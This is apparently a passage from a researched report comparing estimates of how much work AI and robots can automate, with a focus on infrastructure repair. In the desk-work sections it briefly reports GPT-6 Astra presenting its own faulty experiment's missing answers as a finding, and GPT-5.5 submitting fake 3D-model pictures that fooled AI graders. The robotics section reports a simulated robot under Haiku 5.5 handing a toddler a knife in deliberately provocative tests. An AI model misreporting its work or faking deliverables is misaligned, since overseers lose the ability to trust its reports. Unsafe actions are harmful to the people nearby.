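McKinsey's more recent estimate is higher overall. In *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) concluded that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. "Agents", which they define broadly as machines that do non-physical work, account for 44 points of this, and "robots", machines that do physical work, account for 13. The 57% is the cautious end of their experts' estimates, which go up to 65%. Both figures include technology that has worked only in a laboratory.

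Work that needs physical capabilities makes up 35% of all hours, so the 13 points attributed to robots are about 37% of that work. The equivalent share for non-physical work is 68%. Yee and colleagues say people will mostly continue to do building and maintenance jobs, along with many in healthcare. They don't treat the 57% as a forecast of job losses, and they note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread.

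### Two estimates from 2026

McKinsey, like Frey and Osborne, counted a task as automatable if the technology was good enough. *Global Automation Atlas* also considers local conditions. It used an LLM to judge whether available technology could take over a meaningful part of the labour in each of 18,797 tasks, at a cost that made sense in each of 124 economies. The share of tasks exposed to automation by this measure ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

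The tasks were the same in every country, so the range reflects differences in local conditions. When the researchers replaced American conditions with local ones, 43.2% of the judgements for low-income countries changed from exposed to not exposed, compared with 6.7% for high-income countries. The model's written reasons suggest that automation is easier where firms already have machinery, digital records and connected systems, and harder where the work depends on local knowledge.

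To check whether the LLM had simply given poor countries low scores, *Global Automation Atlas* used the scores to predict firms' actual use of technology. Country-specific scores predicted it better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries. Adding them to existing measures of countries' readiness for AI also improved predictions of AI use in 19 of 23. These results are better evidence for the differences in scores between countries than for the level of any one country's scores, which still depends on the LLM's judgement.

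Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, asked what would have to be true for AI to halve the time a task takes. They scored each task from 0 to 4 on three separate scales:

- Cognitive complexity, from self-evident actions to original discovery.
- Deployment difficulty, from purely digital work to physical work that requires split-second coordination.
- Regulatory restrictions, from none to a requirement for a morally responsible human.

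They also scored the parts of compound tasks separately. For heating systems, they gave diagnosis a 2 for complexity and a 0 for deployment. They gave repair a 1 for complexity but a 3 for deployment, the level for handling objects in variable, partly unpredictable surroundings.

They found that 40.2% of US labour time goes on tasks that are purely digital, need no more than everyday judgement and face no professional or legal barrier. Professional standards, laws and the need for human responsibility block the automation of a further 19.6%. Hands-on repair is outside the 40.2% because it isn't purely digital, so better AI reasoning would not bring it in.

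### Why the numbers differ

| Estimate | Result | Unit | Technology | Conditions | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% of US employment | Workers in occupations with a probability above 70% | Machine learning and mobile robots | Technical capability only | "Perhaps a decade or two" from 2013 |
| Arntz and colleagues | 9% of US jobs, 9% across 21 countries | Individual jobs at 70% or more | As above | As above | As above |
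| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 14% across 32 countries | Individual jobs above 70% | As above | As above | As above |
| *The technical potential for automation in the US* | 78% of predictable and 25% of unpredictable physical work | Working time | Demonstrated technology, adapted to the task | Technical capability only | Technology of the time |
| Yee and colleagues | 57% of US work | Working time | Software and robots, including laboratory demonstrations | Technical capability only | Technology of 2024 |
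| *Global Automation Atlas* | 3.3% to 61.6%, by country | Tasks | Any automation, with or without AI | Economically credible in that country | Technology of 2026 |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | 40.2% of US labour time | Time on tasks that AI could at least halve | AI software only | No professional or legal barrier | Technology of 2026 |

The choice of unit alone can produce most of the spread. The American figures of 47% and 9% are based on the same 70 labels and almost the same threshold, but differ because the first was calculated by scoring occupations and the second by scoring workers. Conditions can have an even larger effect, as in the 58-point gap between South Sudan and China.

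Estimates also depend on which technologies they count. Without robots, McKinsey's 57% falls to 44%, close to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 40.2%. The match is partly luck, because Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga excluded work that regulation protects and McKinsey didn't. Including that work would raise the 40.2% to as much as 59.8%. The two estimates also use different standards, since halving the time a worker needs is easier than replacing the worker.

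Estimates for robots still differ. McKinsey estimates that robots could do 13% of working hours, even with laboratory demonstrations included, while Anthropic's estimate for robots is 34%, mostly in limited settings. Differences in the table's columns don't obviously explain that gap.

### Checking the 2013 forecast

Predictions about automation have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. Frey and Osborne recall that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. They also cite Levy and Murnane, two of the economists behind the routine-task model, who thought in 2004 that driving in traffic was too hard for computers. Google announced its self-driving cars six years later.

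Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033, so it's too early to judge their forecast fully. They also said they were not predicting how many jobs would actually disappear. Still, if their ranking of occupations was useful, the high-risk ones should have done worse since then.

The best follow-up, the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), supports that in part. It looked at employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. It used Nedelkoska and Quintini's risk scores, so it tests Frey and Osborne's judgements only indirectly. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. It did not grow more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk, or in countries that installed more robots.

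Individual occupations followed the pattern loosely. The number of miscellaneous clerical workers fell by 13.5%, consistent with their risk scores. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the threshold, yet their numbers grew faster than those of any other group except computing professionals. Electrical and building trades both had above-average risk, and employment in each grew by less than the 12% average across occupations.

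Those figures end before the pandemic and the widespread use of LLMs. More recent evidence covers only a few occupations, and suggests that Frey and Osborne misjudged which bottleneck would be overcome first. They gave applications developers a 4% chance of automation and computer programmers 48%. Yee and colleagues cite early reports that companies have slowed their hiring of entry-level programmers and analysts, whose tasks AI does particularly well. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians 5% because their work requires creativity. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that the best AI models' scores on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from under 2% in November 2024 to 50% on the first three tiers by March 2026.

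Driving has come closer to the forecast, though slowly. Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of automation, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that the robotaxi company Waymo now provides more than 450,000 paid rides a week in over 15 cities. Most taxis elsewhere still have a driver. Frey and Osborne also doubted that engineers would fully solve the problem of manipulating objects within a decade or two, and that doubt has held up so far. Yee and colleagues still judge that most physical work demands dexterity and awareness that machines can't reliably match.

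### Why employment is an imperfect test

Employment figures record how many people firms pay, which depends on much more than what machines can do. The number of workers an industry needs is roughly

$$L = a \times Q$$

where *a* is the labour needed for each unit of output and *Q* is the amount of output. Automation lowers *a*, but it can also lower prices and so raise *Q*. If a new machine cuts the labour in each repair by 20% and cheaper repairs lead customers to order 30% more of them, employment becomes 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times what it was. The machine has taken over a fifth of the work, and the industry employs 4% more people.

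Radiology looks like a case of this kind. According to Yee and colleagues, employment of American radiologists grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI got much better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while introducing hundreds of AI models. The doctors now spend more time on complex decisions and on patients, a change that the number of radiologists alone would not show.

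Employment also stays the same when firms don't use a machine that could do the work. Jobs can disappear without automation too, for instance when production moves abroad or demand falls. The OECD's growth figures partly reflect recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, since the countries that had lost the most jobs tended to regain the most.

Employment is an especially poor guide to how much of a repair crew's work has been automated, because it also depends on the condition of the pipes. A city that replaces its old water mains will have fewer leaks and need fewer people to fix them, even without automation. If it neglects the mains instead, it may hire more repairers while machines take over part of their work.

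## How much desk work can AI do now?

Researchers can test AI on desk work, which people do with documents and software, by giving a model the work and asking people who know the job to judge the result. This is a more direct measure of what AI can do than employment figures. Results depend heavily on how much of a job the model has to do at once. In 2025 the best models gave usable answers to about 70% of short, self-contained written tasks, but the best result on complete freelance projects by July 2026 was 16%.

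### Short written tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the broadest test of this kind. They used GPT-4 to select, from O*NET's 18,786 tasks, the 11,768 on which an LLM could save at least a tenth of the worker's time. This threshold is much looser than the one-half that Eloundou and colleagues required, but it still excludes purely physical work. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of the tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to complete it. Five LLMs from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in up to 700 words.

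The judges had at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know that AI had written the answers. After confirming that an example was realistic, they scored the answers by what a manager would think of them, from 1 to 9 as in Lyu and Thompson's study. A 7 meant "minimally sufficient" and was the lowest score for an answer usable without edits. By July 2026, Mertens and colleagues had 60,845 scores covering 6,648 tasks.

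| Standard, without edits | Score | Share of answers, all 41 models | Projection for the best models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7 or more | 60% | 88–97% |
| As good as an average worker | 8 or more | 50% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 9 | 27% | 78–91% |

The shares for all 41 models combine results from strong and weak ones. For the best models available at the time, the success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, a failure rate of 40% in mid-2024 would fall to about 20% at the end of 2026 and 10% in mid-2029, in line with their projection for 2030.

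They call the projection an upper bound because computing power and algorithms may not keep improving as fast as they have. But the newest model in their data dates from August 2025, so the projection can't reflect any change of pace since then.

### Gradual or sudden progress

Mertens and colleagues also examined whether AI takes over tasks gradually or in sudden jumps. Earlier work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had suggested jumps. In METR's tests of research and programming, models nearly always succeeded at short tasks and nearly always failed at long ones. As models improved, their success rate on tasks of a given length would therefore go from almost zero to almost 100% within a short time. Mertens and colleagues call this a "crashing wave", and contrast it with a "rising tide", in which success rates rise slowly for tasks of every length.

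The two patterns differ in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the minimally sufficient standard, Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve to all their scores:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.02 - 0.27 \log_{10} T)}}$$

*T* is the number of minutes a person needs for the task. The equation gives a success rate of 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. Its slope is 0.27, but METR's data gave a slope of 1.08. With that steeper slope, a model that succeeded at 63% of one-hour tasks would succeed at only 37% of ten-hour tasks.

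Newer models raised the curve by roughly the same amount at every task length, which is the rising tide. Mertens and colleagues found that errors in the judges' time estimates could have flattened the curve only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. Many of METR's tasks have one correct answer, such as finding a particular bug, so a single mistake can ruin hours of work. A staff training plan can still be usable if it contains a weak paragraph.

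The flat curve makes one popular measure of progress misleading. METR tracks the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, and how quickly that length doubles. On the curve above, raising every success rate by about six percentage points makes the model as likely to complete ten-hour tasks as it was to complete one-hour tasks before. The measured length grows tenfold, although the model completes only slightly more of its work. The doubling time is also unstable. Mertens and colleagues put it at 3.8 months in preliminary results from March 2026, based on about 17,000 scores, and at 2.7 months with the larger dataset, though their estimate of how fast the failure rate falls hardly changed.

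### Complete projects

A 150-word example leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Mertens and colleagues had to exclude tasks that depended on opening files, using other software or talking to people repeatedly. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, comes closer to a real assignment. It consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. The projects came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver a finished product, such as an animation, an architectural design or a web app. Human evaluators compare it with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least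 as good.

When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. The median project in the test takes a professional 11.5 hours.

Part of the gain probably came from a better set-up. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the finished files and sending them back with a list of faults until it found no more or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other two only $50, so the comparison between them isn't quite fair. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because US export controls interrupted the test, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

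The average project paid a freelancer $600. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every attempt, computing would cost about $930 per acceptable project, because about five out of six attempts fail. The computing cost could be lower if some attempts used less than the full budget, but somebody would also have to be paid to check which attempts succeeded.

Agents do better on shorter assignments. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But the best model scored only 12% in the first published results from *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test that concentrates on fields where its creators expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design, finance and law. OpenAI's GDPval covers a broader range of work, comparing AI with professionals across 44 occupations.

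### Which desk tasks are still hard

A task's length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Length made little difference in Mertens and colleagues' data, and 新智元 reports that the expected link between a project's length and its difficulty for AI also did not hold on the Remote Labor Index.

How clever a person would have to be to do a task is also a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. But when Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on everyday work at Epoch AI, none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

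An earlier round of the same test consisted of 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee.

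The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still designed a graph with far too much in it. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on how much text they could produce so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

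Both mistakes are easy to make when nothing in the task reveals an error. A model that writes a formal proof can run a checker after every step, but no such program exists to detect a cluttered graph or a badly designed experiment. A second AI model is of limited help as a checker. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with AI, the automated scores for GPT-5.5 were almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model.

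A person therefore still has to check most of this work, which uses up some of the time the AI saves. Once a model gets a task right nearly every time, the amount of checking can fall quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### How much firms use it

Large companies have adopted AI more slowly than its test scores have risen. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied the annual reports that about 500 of the largest American companies filed with the financial regulator, in which materially false statements are illegal. They used GPT-5-mini to score each company, based on its paragraphs about AI, from 1 (no evidence of current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business).

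In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected it to save or earn money. Only 5% had scored 4 or 5 in 2022. Two-thirds of the companies scoring 4 or 5 were in the technology sector. Among utilities, which own many of the pipes and power lines, none scored 5, 3% scored 4, and 48% gave no evidence of using AI.

Annual reports are an imperfect source, since a company may not mention that its staff use chatbots. GPT-5-mini's scores could also all be too high or all be too low. The ranking of industries is probably sound, because it agrees fairly well with a US Census Bureau survey (correlation of 0.76). In late April 2026, that survey found that 19.8% of American businesses had used AI for any purpose in the previous two weeks.

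Yu and colleagues attribute the slow pace partly to errors, since a firm can't hand over a whole process while the AI still gets some steps wrong. Firms also have to reorganise work and retrain people, which can lower profits before it raises them, and they have reason to let others discover the risks first. Price matters too. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, an update on GDPx, that many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2.

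### The desk work in a repair job

Repairing a water main or a power line also involves desk work. Somebody has to schedule the crew, look up the fault in a manual, apply for a permit to dig and record what the crew did.

AI is good at the written part of repair work. Mertens and colleagues found that, of 22 groups of occupations, AI had the highest success rate in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, compared with 56% in computer and mathematical occupations and 50% in legal ones. Exposure rankings are almost the reverse, with programmers near the top and repairers near the bottom, because exposure depends on how much of a job consists of text, while the success rate depends on how well AI handles that text. The 69% is based on only 920 scores. It includes models from as far back as 2023, so current ones should do better.

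Such a test leaves out the part of diagnosis where someone collects the facts. An LLM can search a long manual for the likely causes of a fault code, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rated the diagnosis of heating systems as purely digital work. But the model in the test received all the facts it needed, while a technician on a call-out has to collect them first by taking a pressure reading or listening to a pump. Some wrong answers also matter more than others. If the model names the wrong fuse, the technician can find out in a minute, but if it gets the location of a leak wrong, the crew may dig up the street for nothing.

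Permits and records are mostly forms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as able to fill in online forms and update customer records, though this is the company's description of its own product, not a test on permits. The authority still has to approve the permit application. The difficulty with records is often that the old ones are wrong, and no model can work out from a faulty map where a pipe runs.

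There is little good evidence on how many repair firms use AI for any of this. Contractor (2026), a trade magazine, reports that adoption is accelerating among plumbing, electrical and heating contractors, but its source is a report by ServiceTitan, which sells software to such firms and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic's observed exposure measure can't show how many firms use AI, because it automatically scores hands-on tasks as zero.

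Repairers spend little of their day on paperwork, which also limits the possible gain. If paperwork takes one hour of an eight-hour shift and AI does all of it, the repairer has eight hours for repairs instead of seven, or about 14% more. Better diagnosis could save more time than that if it spares the crew a second visit, but somebody still has to make the repair.

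## How much physical work can robots do now?

Anthropic concluded in a 2026 study that robots can do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but only about 1% of all work in places that haven't been set up for them. General repair was among the kinds of work where they could do the least. A few weeks later, Sartor and colleagues ranked installation and repair among the kinds of work most exposed to robots. The two results are compatible because Anthropic rated what robots have already done, while Sartor and colleagues rated how much a job relies on abilities that robot developers are trying to build.

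### Rating tasks by setting

In a study for Anthropic, Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff reviewed O*NET's roughly 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. For physical tasks, they judged whether any existing robot could do the work and in what kind of place. According to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, their definition of a robot includes an automatic car wash but not a surgical system that a doctor controls throughout.

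Each task got one of four levels:

- E0: no existing robot can do it.
- E1: a robot can do it in a setting built for robots, such as an assembly line.
- E2: a robot can do it in an orderly workplace, such as a warehouse where people also work.
- E3: a robot can do it in an unstructured setting, such as a city street.

These labels are easy to confuse with the ones Eloundou and colleagues used for LLMs, where E1 marks the most exposed tasks. In the robot study, E1 marks the most limited kind of success and E3 marks the greatest exposure. The LLM labels are also about saving a worker's time, while the robot labels are about a machine doing the task itself.

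최 reports that physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours and that robots can do 74% of that work at level E1 or above, which gives the headline figure of 34% of all working hours. Only about 1% of all work reaches E3, so of every 34 hours of work robots could do, they could do roughly one on a street.

That 1% is the more relevant figure for infrastructure. A water company can send a pump to a workshop, which it could in principle arrange to suit a robot, but it has to repair a buried main in place. Even a workshop designed for robots would not help much at present, because Legate-Yang and Massenkoff found that robots could do little general repair work in highly controlled settings either. Taxi drivers and warehouse packers were the most exposed to automation.

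A separate review of individual robots by Rivière and Denain supports this order. They found that companies already use robots that travel from place to place, including to deliver food in several cities, but don't yet use robots for most industrial and household tasks. They also warn that a robot can do a task in a demonstration and still fail at it often in everyday use. Anthropic's ratings depend on demonstrations, so the 34% may be too high even for the limited settings it describes.

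The study's estimate is 21 points above McKinsey's, which put the robots' share of US working hours at 13%. McKinsey classed 35% of hours as physical work, while Anthropic classed 46%. If Anthropic had used the smaller figure, its estimate would have been 0.35 × 74%, or about 26%, so the wider definition accounts for about 8 of the 21 points. The other 13 come from different judgements about what robots can do. A likely reason is that Anthropic counted tasks that robots can do only in a setting built for them.

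Robots and LLMs can do few of the same tasks. Together they could do or speed up tasks that make up about 80% of working hours, according to Anthropic, and the rest is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Physical work that robots can't do, which includes most hands-on repair, makes up 12% of all hours (46 minus 34), so it accounts for at most 12 of the remaining 20 percentage points.

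### What the robots would cost

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff calculated the 0.3% of working hours for which robots are cost-competitive by estimating the yearly cost of getting one worker's output from robots. According to 中村's Japanese commentary on the study, *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (2026), this includes buying and installing the machines, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Slow robots are expensive on this measure because, if a robot does half as much work in a year as a person, the employer has to buy, install and maintain two.

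Packing is one of the few occupations in which robots are competitive. 최 reports that they can do 97% of a packer's work, which leaves little for a person or extra machinery to do.

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If that continues, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff expect the cost-competitive share to reach 10% in about 40 years. A simple calculation shows what this implies. Suppose a robot costs *r* times as much as a worker today, wages stay the same and all the robot's costs fall by 3% a year. It then matches the worker's cost after *t* years, where

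$$r \times 0.97^{\,t} = 1, \qquad t = \frac{\ln r}{-\ln 0.97}$$

In 40 years a robot would cost about 30% of what it does now, so robots that cost up to 3.4 times as much as a worker today would be competitive. Automating the whole job of welding costs about five times as much as the worker, so it would take about 53 years to become competitive.

The 40-year estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If costs fell by 6% a year instead of 3%, the same fall would take 20 years. If they fell by 3% a year while wages rose by 1%, it would take about 30. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff examined a case in which progress speeds up, but 中村 points out that they held wages and the content of jobs fixed. 中村 also notes that it is still unclear how fast robots will spread.

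The current figure of 0.3% is sensitive to robot prices too. 최 reports that a 20% fall in prices would raise it to 0.8%. The study used Claude to estimate costs, so if true prices are a fifth lower than those estimates, today's figure is already 0.8%. Robots would still be too expensive for almost all work, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on exact prices.

Firms may buy more robots long before robots are cheaper than human workers for a tenth of all work. InternetUA mentions business surveys suggesting that robot use in the US could almost double within three years, which is possible because current use is low. Anthropic expects the growth to come mainly in sectors that already use robots, such as transport and warehousing. A price cut would not yet make a difference for most repair tasks, because no robot on sale can do them.

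### How fast robots have gained ground

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also looked back to 1977. They found that in each year robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. The gain applies to the work still left, so it shrinks as robots advance. Robots now can't do 26% of physical work, and at the same pace the share they could do after *t* more years would be

$$F_t = 1 - 0.26 \times 0.98^{\,t}$$

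This gives 79% in ten years and 83% in twenty, compared with 74% now.

Extending the same equation back to 1977 suggests that robots could already do about 30% of physical work then. That share is surprisingly large, probably in part because the study defines robots broadly enough to include machines as simple as a car wash.

The trend is also less informative about repair than about physical work in general. If a task is counted once a robot can do it in any setting, as in the 34%, the total rises when a robot first does the task on an assembly line but not when it later learns to do it on the street. Repair requires both steps, so the total could rise steadily for years without robots getting any closer to fixing a burst main, or barely move while they improved greatly in unstructured settings.

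Past progress may also be a poor guide because engineers are changing how they control robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose AI models have begun to control robots well. In the past year, one such model, Astra, outperformed the best specialised robot models at manipulation.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues got less encouraging results in their own experiments. They put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations, and the models often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. When the researchers described the same situations in text, the models nearly always behaved well. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use, but the results show that a model can reason well about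 a written description of a situation and still misread that situation when controlling a robot.

Wages and employment are another way to check Anthropic's ratings. Over the past 50 years, both fell further in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs, as one would expect if the ratings identify work that machines took over. But many factory jobs that are highly exposed to robots also moved abroad during those decades, so robots may have caused only part of the decline. In an earlier paper on LLMs, Anthropic noted that studies of how industrial robots affect employment reach opposing conclusions.

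### Matching jobs to robot abilities

Sartor and colleagues started with the capabilities that robotics researchers are trying to build. They used Google's Gemini model to extract categories from 78 academic, industry and standards documents and merge them into 16 capabilities in eight groups. The manipulation group, for example, consists of grasping, fine movements within the hand, tool use and handling soft or otherwise unpredictable objects. Other groups include movement, navigation, perception and working with people.

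The next step adapted Felten and colleagues' method for AI, replacing AI applications with robot capabilities. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rated how closely each of the 16 capabilities related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 4. It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, five times in each of four roles, such as robotics engineer and occupational therapist. Dividing the average rating by four gives a relatedness score *X_ca* between 0 and 1. Fine movement within the hand scored 1 with finger dexterity, while flying and swimming scored 0 with written comprehension.

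Adding an ability's scores across all capabilities gives its total, *R_a*. An occupation's raw Robotics Occupational Exposure, or ROE, is an average of these totals, weighted by how much the occupation needs each ability:

$$R_a = \sum_{c=1}^{16} X_{ca}, \qquad \text{ROE}_o = \frac{\sum_a R_a\, w_{oa}}{\sum_a w_{oa}}, \qquad w_{oa} = \frac{I_{oa}}{5} \times \frac{L_{oa}}{7}$$

*I_oa* is how important ability *a* is to occupation *o*, on O*NET's scale from 1 to 5, and *L_oa* is the level of that ability the occupation requires, on a scale from 0 to 7.

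A made-up case with two abilities shows how this works. Manual dexterity has an *R_a* of 7.00 and written comprehension 1.06. Suppose a repairer's weights are 0.40 for dexterity and 0.30 for reading, while a clerk's are 0.10 and 0.48. Then

$$\text{repairer: } \frac{7.00 \times 0.40 + 1.06 \times 0.30}{0.70} \approx 4.5 \qquad \text{clerk: } \frac{7.00 \times 0.10 + 1.06 \times 0.48}{0.58} \approx 2.1$$

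The repairer scores higher because more of the job consists of the kind of task robots are meant to do. The score doesn't account for how well robots do those tasks.

Sartor and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the average occupation has a score of 0 and one standard deviation equals 1. Of the 774 occupations, pile-driver operators ranked first and university teachers of foreign languages ranked last. Operators of railway track maintenance equipment were in the top 20.

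The comparison between robots and AI covered 682 occupations that also had a score for exposure to language models. Installation and repair jobs averaged 0.92 standard deviations above the mean for robots, the fifth highest of 22 job families, and 0.84 below the mean for AI. Construction, which includes plumbers and electricians in the US government's classification, had both the highest robot score (1.12) and the lowest AI score (−1.33). The two rankings of job families were nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.93.

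### Why repair scores low in one study and high in the other

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from the instructions given to GPT-OSS-20B. Sartor and colleagues told the model to assume the robot already had the capability in question, and to ignore cost, reliability, regulation and whether today's robots could do the work.

Freeing a seized valve behind a boiler takes manual dexterity, a steady arm and strength. A job full of such work gets a high ROE because these abilities relate closely to what robots are meant to do. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's method depends on whether a robot has done such work. If none has, the rating is E0, even if many laboratories are working on the problem.

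| | Anthropic | Sartor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the rating measures | Whether an existing robot can do a task, and in what setting | How closely a robot capability relates to a human ability |
| What the AI rated | Tasks in about 900 occupations | 832 pairs of capability and ability |
| Result for repair | General repair among the least exposed work | Installation and repair 0.92 standard deviations above average |
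| What it leaves out | Abilities that robots don't yet have | Current performance, cost and regulation |

The two results also cover somewhat different groups of workers. Anthropic's concerns general repair jobs, whereas the average of 0.92 covers about six million installation and repair workers, from car mechanics to power-line installers, and the figure could vary widely among them. But the gap between the results is too wide for this difference to be the main explanation.

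Driving ranks high in both studies, so developers have tried to automate it and have partly succeeded. Repair ranks high only in Sartor and colleagues' study, so developers are working on the abilities it needs but have not produced a robot that can do much of it. If they succeed, repair will be among the work most affected. The ROE does not predict when that might happen.

Both studies also find that exposed workers tend to be men with less education and lower pay, the reverse of the usual pattern for exposure to LLMs. Their agreement only modestly supports either method, because almost any measure of physical work would give the same result.

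### Adding capabilities that a repair needs together

Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how much work could be affected. The average occupation scores 0 by construction, whether robots can do everything or nothing. A score of 0.92 therefore can't be converted into a share of a repairer's hours.

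The index also adds capabilities together, although many tasks need several at once. To tighten a clamp around a leaking pipe, a robot has to see the clamp, reach it, grip the tool and feel when to stop turning. If it succeeded at each step 90% of the time, and failures were independent, it would complete the job only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Without a sense of touch, it might crush the pipe even if it did the rest well.

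Sartor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and one of their own tests shows how it could mislead. They removed one capability at a time and recalculated the ranking of jobs. Of the 16 capabilities, touch and force sensing mattered least, and removing it moved the average occupation by only 0.4 percentile points. The test measured how much each capability affects the ranking, so it doesn't show whether a robot could finish a job without touch. Removing all four manipulation capabilities together had 2.5 times the effect of removing them separately, because any one of them can partly stand in for another in the sum.

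Some individual results are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The index places airline pilots among the 20 most exposed occupations without accounting for who is responsible for the passengers. Pilots probably rank so high because spatial orientation, the ability to know where one is in relation to other things, has the highest total of the 52 abilities.

### AI models as raters

Both studies rely on AI models for their ratings, and AI models are generally better at ranking things than at estimating absolute values. This is a bigger problem for Anthropic's study, because its best-known results, the 34% and the 0.3%, are absolute values. 中村 notes that Claude helped analyse the jobs and estimated working time, robots' abilities and costs. Nobody measured these figures in actual workplaces. A slightly stricter definition of doing a task would lower the 34%. The finding that robots can do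 more of a taxi driver's work than a repairer's is more reliable, because it is a ranking.

Errors in the overall level of the scores matter less for Sartor and colleagues, because rescaling removes that level. Their four simulated experts ranked occupations almost identically, with correlations above 0.998. But one model played all four roles, so the agreement mostly shows that changing the role made little difference. They also repeated the ratings with a second model, Qwen3-14B, and surveyed people. The survey again showed a reasonable order at the wrong level, and they advise using the ROE only as a ranking.

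In Anthropic's method, when Claude had no direct example of a robot doing a task, it sometimes inferred the answer from a similar task. This is reasonable for packing boxes of different sizes but riskier for repair, where two tasks can have nearly the same description and differ mainly in the condition of the parts. For example, a robot that tightens new bolts on an assembly line may be unable to loosen rusted ones in a flooded chamber.

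## What does repairing a main, a power line or a building involve?

Repairing a burst water main, the pipe that supplies a street, takes a crew of about six and usually less than a day. The repair itself may be bolting a metal clamp around the pipe. Most of the other steps are for reaching the pipe safely and making sure the water is fit to drink afterwards. Repairs to power lines and old buildings involve fewer steps, but workers still have to find the fault before they know what repair is needed.

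### How often mains break

Water mains in the US and Canada break about 260,000 times a year, as Barfuss found in *Water Main Break Rates in the USA and Canada* (2023). The study, from Utah State University, surveyed 802 utilities that own 17% of the two countries' mains. They reported 11.1 breaks a year for every 100 miles of pipe, and the total follows from the length of the whole network:

$$2{,}333{,}000 \text{ miles} \times \frac{11.1}{100} \approx 259{,}000$$

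Maintaining and repairing mains costs about $2.6 billion a year, or $10,000 per break. The average utility in the survey has 505 miles of mains, so at the average break rate it would have about 56 breaks a year, roughly one a week.

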